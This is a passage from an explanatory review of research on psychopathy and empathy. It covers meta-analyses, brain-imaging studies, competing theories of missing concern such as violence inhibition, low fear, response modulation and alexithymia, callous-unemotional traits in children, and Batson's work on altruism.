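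The pooled averages could be too large because some results are missing. Larsen and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis because more than a third of the studies gave incomplete statistics and more than a fifth of all results were unreported. They estimated that about half of the data would have been missing or filled in by guesswork. Researchers are more likely to leave out the numbers for null results. If the reported half of a literature averaged −.20 and the missing half averaged zero, the true average would be −.10, half of what a meta-analysis of the reported results would find. Larsen and colleagues' own method can underestimate effects, because it counts a real effect as a null when a small study fails to detect it.

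The choice of comparison group probably matters as well. Studies that use the checklist mostly compare prisoners with other prisoners, many of whom are antisocial without being psychopathic, and antisocial groups have low cognitive empathy themselves. If the gaps that Campos and colleagues found are all measured against the general public, psychopathic prisoners would be 0.22 standard deviations below the public on cognitive empathy, while other prisoners might be 0.43 below. The psychopathic group would then not look impaired next to other prisoners. For affective empathy, the gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.29. However, Song and colleagues found no reliable difference between institutional and community samples on theory-of-mind tasks, which counts against this explanation.

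Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, gave 204 Spanish inmates the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which shows 36 photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four adjectives describes each person's state of mind. One of the researchers also interviewed each inmate and gave them two psychopathy ratings. Neither rating had a clear link with the test scores. Inmates with more impulsive lifestyles did slightly better, but younger inmates also did better, and the link with lifestyle disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age. Some psychologists think the test measures the recognition of emotions rather than theory of mind.

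Self-report questionnaires also produce different results from tasks. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, gave both to the same 227 British adults. Participants rated their own cognitive and affective empathy on a questionnaire. For each of 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, they also chose the emotion from four options and rated from 0 to 9 how much they empathised with the person.

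People with more psychopathic traits described themselves as worse at understanding others, but they picked the right emotion about as often as other people did. They reported less affective empathy on both measures. Utanğaç and Lander cite a meta-analysis in which self-reports explained only about 1 percent of the variation in scores on tests of cognitive empathy, so people who say they are bad at working out what others feel may be quite good at it.

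Two features of the study weaken the result for affective empathy. Participants rated their own empathy while looking at photographs, which is still a self-report with no correct answer to check it against. The psychopathy questionnaire also has sections on the capacity for affective empathy and on understanding other people's emotions, so some of the correlation exists by definition. Most community studies of callousness and empathy share this problem. It is smaller with the checklist, because a clinician scores the psychopathy and the participant answers the empathy questions.

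The difference between questionnaires and tasks does not settle the dispute either. Larsen and colleagues included both kinds of measure and found mostly nulls, while Song and colleagues included only tasks and found a deficit. Prisoners may also answer questionnaires about their kindness with a parole hearing in mind, which would hide a real deficit.

The textbook view predicts many of the null results, because if psychopathic people understand others normally, they should match faces to emotions as well as anyone. The 89 percent figure combines tests of understanding, where the textbook view expects no difference, with tests of feeling, where it expects a large one. It counts against the idea that psychopathic people lack empathy in every sense, but it is much weaker evidence that they care about others as much as most people do.

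Together, the reviews support modest average deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy among psychopathic people. These deficits are probably smaller than the meta-analytic estimates and somewhat larger for affective than for cognitive empathy. Many highly psychopathic people therefore have ordinary cognitive empathy, and some have ordinary affective empathy too.

### Imagining pain in a brain scanner

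Brain scans let researchers study people's responses to suffering without relying on what they say about themselves. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby brain cells. When healthy people see someone else in pain, several of the brain areas that respond to their own pain also respond. One is the anterior insula, a region folded inside the brain that helps register bodily feelings.

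Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners. Thirty-seven had psychopathy checklist scores of 30 or more, 44 scored from 21 to 29, and 40 scored 20 or below. The researchers matched the groups on age, IQ, past drug abuse and other factors. The most psychopathic group had an average IQ of 103, though the study had excluded anyone with an IQ below 80.

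The men looked at 120 pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. Before each block, the researchers told the men to imagine the situations happening either to themselves or to someone else. A computer tracked the men's eye movements to make sure they were looking.

When the men imagined their own pain, the most psychopathic group responded at least as strongly as the least psychopathic group, and more strongly in the anterior insula. When they imagined someone else's pain, the most psychopathic group had a weaker response in the insula than the least psychopathic group. The amygdala, a brain structure important for fear and emotional learning, responded less to others' pain in men who scored higher on Factor 1, the half of the checklist that covers charm and callousness.

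This reversal counts against the explanation that the men were bored, inattentive or generally unresponsive to pictures of injuries, because they should then have responded weakly in both conditions. It fits the idea that pain matters to psychopathic people when it is their own.

The effects were modest, however. Factor 1 scores correlated at −.27 with the insula response to others' pain, so they accounted for about 7 percent of the variation between men. Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial conduct, correlated almost as strongly (−.25), so the weaker response was not specific to callousness. The insula also responds to many striking events unrelated to pain, so a weaker response could mean less interest rather than less sympathy.

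The more psychopathic men also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards, when they imagined another person in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that some of them may enjoy other people's distress. This is speculative, because the correlation with Factor 1 was only .21 and activity in the ventral striatum does not prove that a person felt pleasure.

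### Scans that point in opposite directions

A Finnish study found stronger responses to other people's suffering, whereas Decety and colleagues had found weaker ones. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* (2021), Nummenmaa, Lukkarinen and colleagues showed Hollywood film clips, some violent, to 19 violent offenders with high psychopathic traits and 19 non-offending men of similar age. While watching violence, the offenders responded more strongly than the other men in the insula, the cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes.

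The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. A film fight shows an aggressor as well as a victim, and a violent man may be following the aggressor, whereas a finger caught in a door has only a victim. Nummenmaa and colleagues told participants only to watch the clips as if at home or in a cinema. They also compared prisoners with men outside prison, so a violent life, rather than psychopathy, could explain the difference. In a separate group of 100 people from the community, the impulsive side of psychopathy had the clearest link with stronger responses to violence.

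In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 brain-imaging studies of adults to see whether the findings were consistent. They focused on the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the front of the brain. Several theories of psychopathy give this area a central role because it helps people weigh outcomes, regulate emotion and think about others. The studies included 1,573 tests of whether its activity or structure varied with psychopathy, and 85.4 percent showed no statistically significant relationship.

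Three of the five researchers, Griffiths, Jalava and Larsen, also worked on the 2025 review of empathy tests, so the two reviews share a method and its weaknesses. The average scanning study had about 60 participants, and Deming and colleagues note that reliably linking personality to brain activity may take hundreds or thousands. With so few people, most tests would give null results even if psychopathy had a small effect on the brain.

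The direction of the significant results is a more serious problem than the number of null results. The brain activity results that Deming and colleagues list add up to 113 tests in which people higher in psychopathy had weaker responses and 74 in which they had stronger ones. If psychopathy caused one small, uniform reduction in activity, nearly all the significant results should have been reductions.

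Larger studies found significant results more often, as expected if there is a real effect. About 7 percent of the activity tests were significant in the smallest third of studies, compared with about 21 percent in the largest third. But the larger studies found increases and decreases at similar rates. The significant results were also scattered across the frontal lobe, and some lay outside the region the original researchers named.

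Some of these contradictions may reflect real differences between tasks. The count includes Decety and colleagues' experiment as both an increase and a decrease in the same part of the brain, because the men's responses depended on whose pain they imagined. Deming and colleagues found fewer null results in studies that asked people to empathise, and they regard this as preliminary evidence that such tasks bring out a difference. But there were only ten of these studies, and three of those with significant results came from the same research group and probably included some of the same prisoners. In Deming and colleagues' own 2020 study of 94 prisoners, all 51 tests were null.

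Brain scans therefore do not independently confirm the textbook view. Nobody can yet tell from a scan whether a person lacks empathy. Deming and colleagues suggest that there may be no single brain profile of psychopathy. People can reach the checklist's cut-off through many different combinations of traits, so a group of "psychopaths" may include people whose brains respond differently to suffering.

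### Able to empathise but not inclined to

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the three conditions of an experiment by Meffert and colleagues (2013). Participants in a scanner watched clips of a hand being hurt, then watched while imagining what the person in the clip was experiencing, and finally went through the events themselves. Deming and colleagues list the study as having 54 participants.

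Meffert and colleagues looked for overlap between participants' brain responses to another person's pain and to their own. Psychopathic participants showed less overlap than controls when they simply watched. The difference shrank when the researchers told them to imagine how the other person felt. According to van Dongen's (2020) review, *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can empathise but do not do so automatically.

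Psychologists call this the difference between the ability to empathise and the propensity to do so. Batchelder and colleagues made the same distinction by writing separate questions about ability and drive. Van Dongen describes an online survey in which people with more dark triad traits scored no worse on a measure of the ability to empathise, but much lower on the disposition to do it.

The distinction between ability and propensity would explain much of the conflict between the reviews. People who are asked what feeling a face shows have been prompted to pay attention, so such tests measure ability. Questionnaires about how often people are moved by others' misfortunes measure propensity. If psychopathic people differ mainly in propensity, tasks should show small differences and questionnaires larger ones, as they did in Utanğaç and Lander's study. The deficit that Song and colleagues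 found in tasks is harder to explain this way, unless some participants did not try.

Decety and colleagues' results are also a problem, because they told their prisoners to imagine someone else in pain and the psychopathic men still responded less. The instructions may explain the difference. Meffert and colleagues told people to think about how the pain feels, but people can picture an accident happening to "someone else" without doing so. Meffert and colleagues' clips also showed a person being hurt, which may have been easier to empathize with than a still photograph shown for 1.4 seconds. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and an experiment with 54 people needs to be repeated in larger groups before much can be concluded from it.

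If Meffert and colleagues are right, a lack of concern may come from what holds a person's attention. A man who feels for a victim only when told to is capable of affective empathy but lacks whatever makes other people feel it unprompted. More intelligence would not obviously help him, since he already understands the victim's situation well enough.

The scans recorded a response to pain, but they cannot distinguish a person who wants the pain to stop from one who is merely uncomfortable or curious. To find out whether the instruction to empathise produces empathic concern, researchers would have to give participants a chance to help the person in the clip by giving something up, with nobody watching, and compare those who had received the instruction with those who had not.

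The distinction also matters for treatment. Decety and colleagues suggest that therapists could begin by having the offender imagine his own pain, which does produce a response, and use that response to help him feel something about the consequences of his actions. But Jones and colleagues warn that training callous boys to recognise emotions might only make them better at manipulating their victims.

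## Explanations of missing concern drawn from psychopathy

Some psychopathic people seem to respond to another person's pain when a researcher tells them to, but not otherwise. Explaining missing concern therefore requires identifying what prompts the response in most people and where that process fails. A person could lose concern and keep a high IQ if concern comes from something more specialised than general reasoning, but not if it comes from general reasoning itself.

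*Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) compares four models of psychopathy: damage to the frontal lobes, poor control of attention, low fear, and an unusual response to other people's distress. The frontal lobe model comes closest to attributing psychopathy to poor reasoning, since the frontal lobes support planning and problem solving. But *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, also by Blair, describes the general version of that model as largely discredited. Researchers have since added an explanation based on how well people understand their own emotions.

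### Other people's distress as a punishment

Many social animals stop attacking when their opponent signals submission. In the 1990s Blair proposed that humans have a similar violence inhibition mechanism, triggered by signs of distress such as a frightened face or crying. In this model, distress cues activate the amygdala, which can make the attacker freeze through its links to deeper brain areas. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, a 2024 review, cites evidence that a sad face can stop children's aggression.

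Freezing explains why a child stops hitting, but not why he doesn't hit again the next day. Blair explains that by aversive conditioning, in which an animal that repeatedly hears a tone before a loud noise comes to react to the tone alone. Suppose a four-year-old pushes his brother and the brother cries. If crying is unpleasant in itself, as a loud noise is, then after a few such episodes the idea of pushing becomes unpleasant too. Distress works as an innate punishment, the counterpart of the innate rewards that teach a child to want other things.

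Blair argues that a victim's distress teaches a child not to push others better than a smack does. The distress follows nearly every push, whereas a smack follows only when an adult is present and willing to use force. Because the parent is the best predictor of a smack, the child learns to fear the parent rather than to avoid pushing.

Blair's later theory, the integrated emotion systems model, extends this to learning from rewards as well as punishments. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, happy expressions act as rewards, just as sad and fearful ones act as punishments. A child who learns poorly from both would also find his parents' company less rewarding. *The amygdala–insula–medial prefrontal cortex–lateral prefrontal cortex pathway and its disorders* offers this as a possible reason why psychopathic people form weak attachments.

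If the mechanism fails, a child who pushes his brother to get a toy sees that his brother is crying and may know exactly why, but the crying doesn't bother him. He has the toy, so he learns that pushing works.

Some of the best evidence for the model comes from moral judgments. From the age of about three and a half, children treat harming someone differently from breaking a convention, such as a dress code. The difference is clearest when researchers ask them to imagine that no rule forbids either act, because most still think hitting is wrong. Blair reports that psychopathic adults, and children with psychopathic tendencies, are least likely to draw the distinction when they imagine there is no rule. They also have weaker bodily reactions to sad and fearful faces. Psychopathic adults were worse than others at understanding which situations cause guilt, but understood happiness, sadness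 and even embarrassment normally.

The evidence about moral judgment looks weaker when studies are pooled. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 people and found only a small link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. If harmful acts never came to feel bad to psychopathic people, one would expect a stronger link, though people can learn the right answers without feeling anything.

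*Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (Stein, Gehrer and colleagues, 2024) poses a more direct problem for Blair's model. The participants were 65 violent offenders and 60 other men. In two of the four experiments, the men searched for the odd face among eight and found it faster when it was fearful. This advantage was as large for the offenders as for the other men. Among the offenders, its correlation with psychopathy scores was close to zero in one task. In the other, the more psychopathic men tended to gain slightly more from fearful faces, the reverse of what Blair's model predicts. Only 21 of the offenders scored 25 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist, so the study is weaker evidence about the most psychopathic people.

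However, a person could notice a fearful face as quickly as anyone and still not mind that someone is afraid, whereas Blair's mechanism requires others' distress to be unpleasant to the observer. The results of Stein and colleagues count against a fault in perceiving distress, but not against a fault in the reaction to it. Brain scans have not reliably located such a fault. Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata (2025) note in *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* that studies do not consistently find an underactive amygdala in psychopathy, and the many null results in the imaging reviews fit that.

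The model also does not fully explain a lack of concern. A child who finds his brother's crying unpleasant has a reason to stop causing it, but he could instead cover his ears or leave the room. Something else has to turn his wish to escape the noise into a wish for his brother to be all right.

Blair's mechanism doesn't depend on reasoning, so it could fail in a person of any IQ, though intelligence would affect what that person does. Blair and his colleagues hold that psychopaths turn to violence when they lack more acceptable ways of getting what they want, according to *The Psychopath*, Metapsychology's review of their book. Whether psychopaths have other ways depends partly on their intelligence and social position, so clever, well-off psychopaths would end up in prisons and clinics less often.

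### Too little fear for punishment to work

The American psychologist David Lykken proposed that psychopathic people are born with less fear than others. In his theory, children learn to avoid forbidden acts mainly through the threat of punishment. A child who has taken money from his mother's purse feels afraid when he hears her coming. He comes to associate the fear with the act, so he feels uneasy the next time he reaches for the purse. Parents, teachers and the law all rely on this unease, which with repetition makes most people avoid forbidden acts even when nobody is watching. A child with little fear knows the rule and may remember the punishment, but the memory does not hold him back, especially if he has something to gain.

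Lykken's 1957 experiment measured how much participants sweated when a buzzer sounded before an electric shock. Most people learn to sweat at the buzzer alone, but the psychopathic participants did so less. In later experiments described by Blair, participants watched a countdown to a shock. Psychopathic offenders reacted much later and less strongly than other offenders, whose reactions grew as the shock approached.

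Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues (2019), in *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, pooled studies of male offenders' bodily responses to threat, such as sweating and the startle reflex. Higher scores on Factor 1 of the Psychopathy Checklist, which covers charm and callousness, were associated with weaker responses (r = −.22, 12 studies, 1,112 men). Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial traits, was unrelated to them (r = −.005, nine studies). The result fits Lykken's theory well, because weaker responses are associated with coldness rather than with crime in general. But Factor 1 scores explain only about 5 percent of the variation in responses, and an earlier review that Kozhuharova and colleagues cite found no such difference between the factors.

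A weak bodily response also occurs outside prison. Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, found that unpleasant pictures increased the startle reflex less in ordinary people with more psychopathic or sadistic traits. Most people in the community who score high on such traits keep the law, so low fear alone does not make someone a criminal.

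Other experiments have found results that Lykken's theory doesn't predict. In *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, primary psychopaths, the type in whom low fear should be clearest, learned to react to a warning signal, while secondary psychopaths did not. Both types had larger amygdala responses than the comparison group. By contrast, *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy as a function of interpersonal and affective disturbances* reports weak or absent learned fear in criminals with extremely high checklist scores. The callous, unemotional traits of the affective facet accounted for most of the effect.

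Some psychopathic people may enjoy what frightens others. In *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal of fear-evoking stimuli*, Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025) had 211 people from the community approach or avoid pleasant and frightening pictures on a screen. Those with more interpersonal and affective psychopathic traits approached the frightening pictures faster (a correlation of −.20 with response time) and rated them less negatively (.37). If such people find fear exciting, threats would not deter them even if their bodies reacted strongly.

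Low fear is also a questionable explanation of missing concern in particular. Fear of punishment teaches a child what will happen to him if he hurts someone, which need not have anything to do with what his victim suffers. A fearless child could care a great deal about his sister, and a timid one could leave her alone only because he is afraid of being caught.

In a community sample of 315 people studied by Burghart and colleagues (2024), boldness, the psychopathic trait closest to fearlessness, had almost no correlation with empathic concern (−.01). It correlated at −.58 with personal distress, the tendency to become overwhelmed when others are in trouble. Bolder people therefore tended to stay calmer in other people's emergencies but cared about them as much as less bold people did. Meanness correlated at −.55 with empathic concern, partly because the meanness scale itself measures lack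 of empathy, among other things.

Defenders of the low-fear explanation can reply that the same fearless temperament becomes boldness in a well-raised child and meanness in a badly raised one. Boldness and meanness correlated at only .11 in the community sample, so if both come from low fear, other influences must determine which one develops. Low fear would then be a risk factor for callousness rather than its cause.

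A fearless child with a high IQ could still work out that punishment is likely and avoid it. A person with low fear could therefore be intelligent and law-abiding without caring about others.

### Attention fixed on a goal

The psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues attribute psychopathy to a problem with attention. Most people who are busy with one thing still pick up signals from outside it. A man arguing over a bill, for example, notices that the waitress's voice is shaking, shifts his attention to her for a moment, and softens his tone. Newman calls this adjustment response modulation. On his account, a psychopathic person's attention does not shift this way while he is pursuing a goal. He could be moved by the waitress's fear, but his attention stays on winning the argument.

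The theory began with animal research. Gorenstein and Newman argued in 1980 that animals with damage to certain brain areas behave like psychopaths, because punishment deterred the animals only when no reward was on offer. Newman later tested people with a card game that pays well at first. The chance of winning then falls by 10 percentage points after every ten cards, so a sensible player eventually stops. Psychopathic adults, and children with psychopathic tendencies, keep playing for too long. Newman argues that they concentrate on winning and don't take in the losses.

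Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 samples with 7,340 people and found a correlation of about .20 between psychopathy and poor response modulation, which they described as small to medium. They also found signs that journals may have favoured positive results. The difficulty extended to information with no emotional content, as would be expected if the problem lies in attention rather than feeling. In several studies, psychopathic people showed normal fear when told to concentrate on a threat. The imaging experiment in which instructions to empathise narrowed the gap between psychopathic and other men also fits this explanation.

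Response modulation cannot easily explain some of the problems psychopathic people have when nothing is competing for their attention. The review *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists several. Psychopathic people are worse at recognising fear in voices, where there is no obvious detail to overlook, and at recognising which written statements would make someone afraid. They also differ from other people on tests that show fearful faces too briefly for attention to play a part.

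The card game result is also inconclusive, because Blair explains it by weak learning from reward and punishment. In his model, a player stops when the brain detects a mismatch between an expected win and an actual loss. A brain that forms only weak expectations will miss a gradual decline. Blair's group found that children with psychopathic tendencies coped when a winning choice suddenly became a losing one, but struggled when the change was less obvious. Trouble noticing things would produce the same pattern, since a sudden reversal is hard to miss.

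Another limit is that poor response modulation was linked to both the impulsive and the cold halves of psychopathy. Because impulsive people share this fault, it can help explain why someone acts without thinking of others, but it does not explain why some people think of others and still don't care.

Of the four hypotheses, response modulation is the closest to a cognitive fault, because attention is part of thinking. Yet it would barely affect an IQ score, because an intelligence test presents one task at a time with everything relevant on the page. A person who ignores whatever lies outside the task might even do better than others in a noisy room. The fault would matter more when important information lies outside the task, as other people's feelings often do. A highly intelligent person could in principle compensate by reminding himself to check how others are reacting, but only if he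 wanted to.

### Not knowing one's own feelings

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, and a tendency to focus on outside events rather than feelings. People with alexithymia have emotions, but may not be able to tell whether a tight chest means they are anxious, angry or ill.

In the self-to-other model of empathy, feeling for others depends partly on this kind of self-knowledge. Empathy begins with emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's mood without necessarily realising where it came from. When a friend cries, my throat tightens. I recognise this as sadness and understand that the sadness is hers. Someone with alexithymia feels the same tightness but cannot tell what it means, and may attribute it to a stuffy room.

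Burghart and colleagues tested whether alexithymia could account for the low empathy of psychopathic people. They gave their community sample and 50 forensic hospital patients questionnaires on all three traits, then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between psychopathy and empathy ran through alexithymia. The estimate is the strength of the path from psychopathy to alexithymia multiplied by that of the path from alexithymia to empathy.

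In the community sample, the path through alexithymia, or difficulty understanding one's own emotions, made up about a quarter of the total effect (−.034 of −.138). Among the patients it made up nearly half (−.051 of −.112), but a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. For meanness, the trait that matters most here, it made up only about 7 percent (−.038 of −.553), so mean people reported less empathy mostly for other reasons.

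Participants answered all the questions on a single occasion, so the analysis cannot show which trait comes first. In the community sample, psychopathy correlated at .31 with alexithymia and −.29 with empathy, and alexithymia and empathy correlated at −.30. If alexithymia comes between psychopathy and low empathy, it accounts for about 25 percent of the link between them. But the same correlations also fit the reverse order, in which psychopathic people have little interest in others' emotions and so never learn to understand their own. In that case, low empathy accounts for about 21 percent of the link between psychopathy and alexithymia.

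The questionnaire results also raise doubts about the self-to-other model, which depends on people being able to identify what they feel. In the community sample, difficulty identifying feelings was unrelated to empathic concern (−.03). Lower concern was associated with difficulty describing feelings (−.26) and most strongly with thinking directed at outside events (−.31). People who would rather talk about facts than feelings reported less concern for others, which may show a lack of interest in feelings rather than an inability to read them.

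The forensic patients reported far more psychopathic traits than the community sample but, after adjustment for age, sex and education, no less empathy and no more alexithymia. Burghart and colleagues suggest that treatment may have helped the patients, that the patients may have learned to give the right answers, or that they may have been unaware of their own deficits. Lack of awareness is a particular problem for measuring alexithymia, because people with the condition cannot identify the feelings they have to report on the questionnaire.

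In another survey, of 515 people, Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023, *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*) found that alexithymia was associated with most psychopathic traits, but people high in boldness had markedly less of it. Meanness was still associated with low cognitive and affective empathy after controlling for alexithymia.

Even if the self-to-other model is right, it may explain affective empathy rather than empathic concern. *The anatomy of empathy* points out that concern does not necessarily involve sharing another person's experience. A neighbour can spend her Saturday on a friend's bank papers without feeling any of the friend's panic. Alexithymia would then damage affective empathy but leave concern possible.

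Intelligence cannot make up for missing information about one's own emotional state, so even a brilliant mathematician could be unable to say whether she was sad. High verbal ability might help people put feelings into words, but it would not help them know which words were accurate.

### Callousness in children

If one of these faults causes missing concern, it should appear early. Psychologists look for signs of callous-unemotional traits in children. *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits* describes these traits as shallow emotions and a lack of care about one's effect on others or about things that matter to most children, such as doing well at school. The American diagnostic manual now includes them, under the label "limited prosocial emotions", to identify a subgroup of children with conduct disorder.

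Children with strong callous-unemotional traits seem to differ from the rest of those with conduct disorder in more than severity. According to the review *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth*, children with conduct disorder and strong callous-unemotional traits tend to have an underactive amygdala response to frightening images, while those with few such traits tend to have an overactive one. A study that combined the two groups could therefore find no difference from other children. The first group is also more likely to hurt people to get something, and the second to lash out when they feel threatened.

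Blair cites a 1997 study in which parenting that encourages empathy was linked to less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional traits of psychopathy. His model predicts this, since a parent who says "look how sad you've made her" relies on the child caring that she is sad. The low-fear explanation instead predicts that warnings and punishments will fail while kindness still works. The study was not an experiment, though, and parents of a cold child may give up on gentle methods because they get nothing back.

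*Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, a review, explains how difficulty recognising emotions could keep empathic concern from developing. Findings are mixed on whether callous children have this difficulty. In *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Emotion Perception Accuracy and Bias in Youths*, a study of 293 school pupils, those with stronger callous-unemotional traits were worse at recognising emotions, particularly fear and anger. In *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?*, a study of 52 boys at a clinic for conduct problems, the callous boys named emotions as accurately as the others but spent less time looking at the eyes of frightened and sad faces.

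Telling callous children to look at the eyes helps them recognize fear, and the same instruction helps patients with a damaged amygdala. The amygdala may normally direct attention to the eyes. If so, the weak response to distress that Blair proposes and the failure to notice distress that Newman proposes could be the same fault, at least for faces.

Researchers study twins to estimate how much of the variation in callousness comes from genes. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually share a home. Suppose identical twins' callousness scores correlate at .60 and fraternal twins' at .35. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of .50, meaning genetic differences account for half of the variation in that population. The shared home accounts for another .10 (.60 minus .50), and the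 remaining .40 comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

Twin studies of callous-unemotional traits generally estimate heritability at roughly 40 to 70 percent. Heritability describes differences within a population, so even these substantial estimates do not show that any one child's coldness is fixed. They also do not favour any one of the four hypotheses, since children could inherit a weak response to distress, a fearless temperament, narrow attention or poor awareness of their own feelings. *COMT Val/Met and Psychopathic Traits in Children and Adolescents* describes the research on genetic and environmental causes as inconclusive.

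Twin studies could also help explain the weak correlation between intelligence and callousness. If some genes both raise callousness and lower IQ, one twin's IQ should predict the other's callousness better in identical pairs than in fraternal ones. If it predicts equally well in both, the shared home is the more likely link. In either case, the correlation would not require reasoning to affect concern directly.

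### Telling the explanations apart

Psychopathy is about as strongly linked to weak threat responses (−.22) as to poor response modulation (.20), so effect sizes don't show which hypothesis is right. However, the hypotheses make different predictions under particular conditions. The table shows how a highly psychopathic person should react, compared with other people, if each hypothesis were the whole explanation.

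| Hypothesis | Another person's distress, when told to attend to it | Threat of a shock, when told to attend to it | Neutral information unrelated to the current goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence inhibition | Weak response | Normal response | Notices normally |
| Integrated emotion systems | Weak response | Weak response | Notices normally |
| Low fear | No clear prediction | Weak response | Notices normally |
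| Response modulation | Normal response | Normal response | Misses it |
| Alexithymia | Body responds, but the person can't say what they feel | Body responds, but the person can't say what they feel | Notices normally |

An experiment could test all of these explanations in the same people by measuring sweating and startle, asking participants what they feel, and varying whether the task directs their attention to the emotional event. Most existing studies have done only one of these three things, with different participants, so a normal response in one study and a weak one in another may only mean that the samples differed. Detecting a correlation of about .20 with 80 percent probability would take nearly 200 people, and comparing one condition with another would take more.

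If attention to the victim restored a normal bodily response in highly psychopathic people, including to voices and written descriptions, that would strongly support response modulation and weaken the case for Blair's model. If their response was weak to others' distress but normal to a shock, that would favour the original violence inhibition mechanism over its successor and over the low-fear explanation. *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear* found that offenders with callous traits were worse at recognising fear in faces, and that this recognition was unrelated to the offenders' own anxiety. This suggests that recognising fear in others and being prone to fear are separate, though anxiety is not the same as a response to immediate threat.

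Long-term studies would also help, because they could show which traits appear before callousness. Researchers could measure toddlers' reactions to crying, their fear, their attention and later their understanding of their own emotions, then see which of these predicts callousness at age ten among children who were equally caring at the start. This would help show whether alexithymia comes before callousness, which a single questionnaire session can't establish.

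Treatment trials are a stronger test because researchers change one thing and check whether concern follows. Burghart and colleagues note that training in emotional awareness has reduced alexithymia among offenders, but that nobody has studied this training specifically in psychopathy. A trial could compare it with training in attention to other people's eyes and voices. As with the instruction to empathise, researchers would need to measure unprompted help that requires some sacrifice from the helper.

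High IQ is compatible with every row of the table. Missing concern would be tied to poor reasoning if callous people failed at hard problems unrelated to emotion or shifting attention, and became more caring as their reasoning improved. The weak correlation between callousness and IQ makes the first unlikely, and none of the four hypotheses predicts the second.

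## Explanations of how ordinary concern for others arises

Theories of psychopathy explain how concern for others might fail, but they mostly assume the process that produces it in everyone else. Something in that process makes people care about others' welfare, which understanding others accurately does not do by itself.

Intelligence clearly helps people model what others think and feel, but researchers disagree about where concern for others comes from. Some think it is a by-product of how brains learn, so any capable learner living among others like itself would acquire some concern. Other researchers think concern depends on a mechanism that evolved for the purpose, and that learning alone would never produce it.

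### Catching other people's feelings

If you watch someone bite into a lemon, your own mouth may pucker. In *Empathy* (2002), Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal based a theory of empathy, the perception-action model, on reactions like this. In their model, perceiving another person's state activates your own representations of that state, which set off bodily responses such as a grimace or a faster heartbeat. This takes no decision and very little reasoning. Representations also change with experience, so someone who has broken an arm may wince harder at another person's fall.

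De Waal (2008) distinguishes emotional contagion, sympathetic concern, and taking the other's perspective, and compares them to the layers of a Russian doll with contagion at its core. On this view, intelligence mainly adds outer layers. An ape that understands why a companion is upset can offer more suitable help, but it helps only because the inner layers already make it care about the companion's distress.

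Animals that reason far less than humans also react to each other's pain. According to Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), rats will not pull a lever for food if it also gives another rat a painful shock. But the refusal does not prove concern, because a rat that merely disliked the other's squealing would also refuse.

Sharing another person's feelings can lead to concern, distress or both. *Empathy is not so perfect!*, an article on how to define empathy, gives the example of a patient with a cancer diagnosis. Sharing the patient's grief and fear usually leads to concern, but it can become intense enough to overwhelm the onlooker. People who regulate their emotions well are less prone to this. Picturing how the patient feels tends to produce concern, while picturing oneself with the diagnosis tends to produce both concern and distress.

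Neither emotional contagion nor Blair's account of distress as a punishment explains why people so often help when they could look away, or shows whether they help for the other person's sake.

### Whether helpers want to help

The American psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades studying whether helping is ever altruistic. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. The opposing view, egoism, is that the ultimate goal of helping is always one's own benefit. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) traces egoism to writers such as La Rochefoucauld, who held that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain.

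Heroic behaviour cannot settle the dispute over whether people help for altruistic or selfish reasons. Batson and Shaw (1991) consider people who gave up their places in a rescue craft. These people may have wanted to save others, but they may also have wanted to escape guilt or to win admiration or a reward in the next life, or they may have misjudged the danger. Batson therefore set up situations in which a selfish helper and an altruistic one would behave differently.

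The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the best-known experiment, from 1981, in detail. Students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she worked on a task. Elaine, an actress on a recording, said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take her place.

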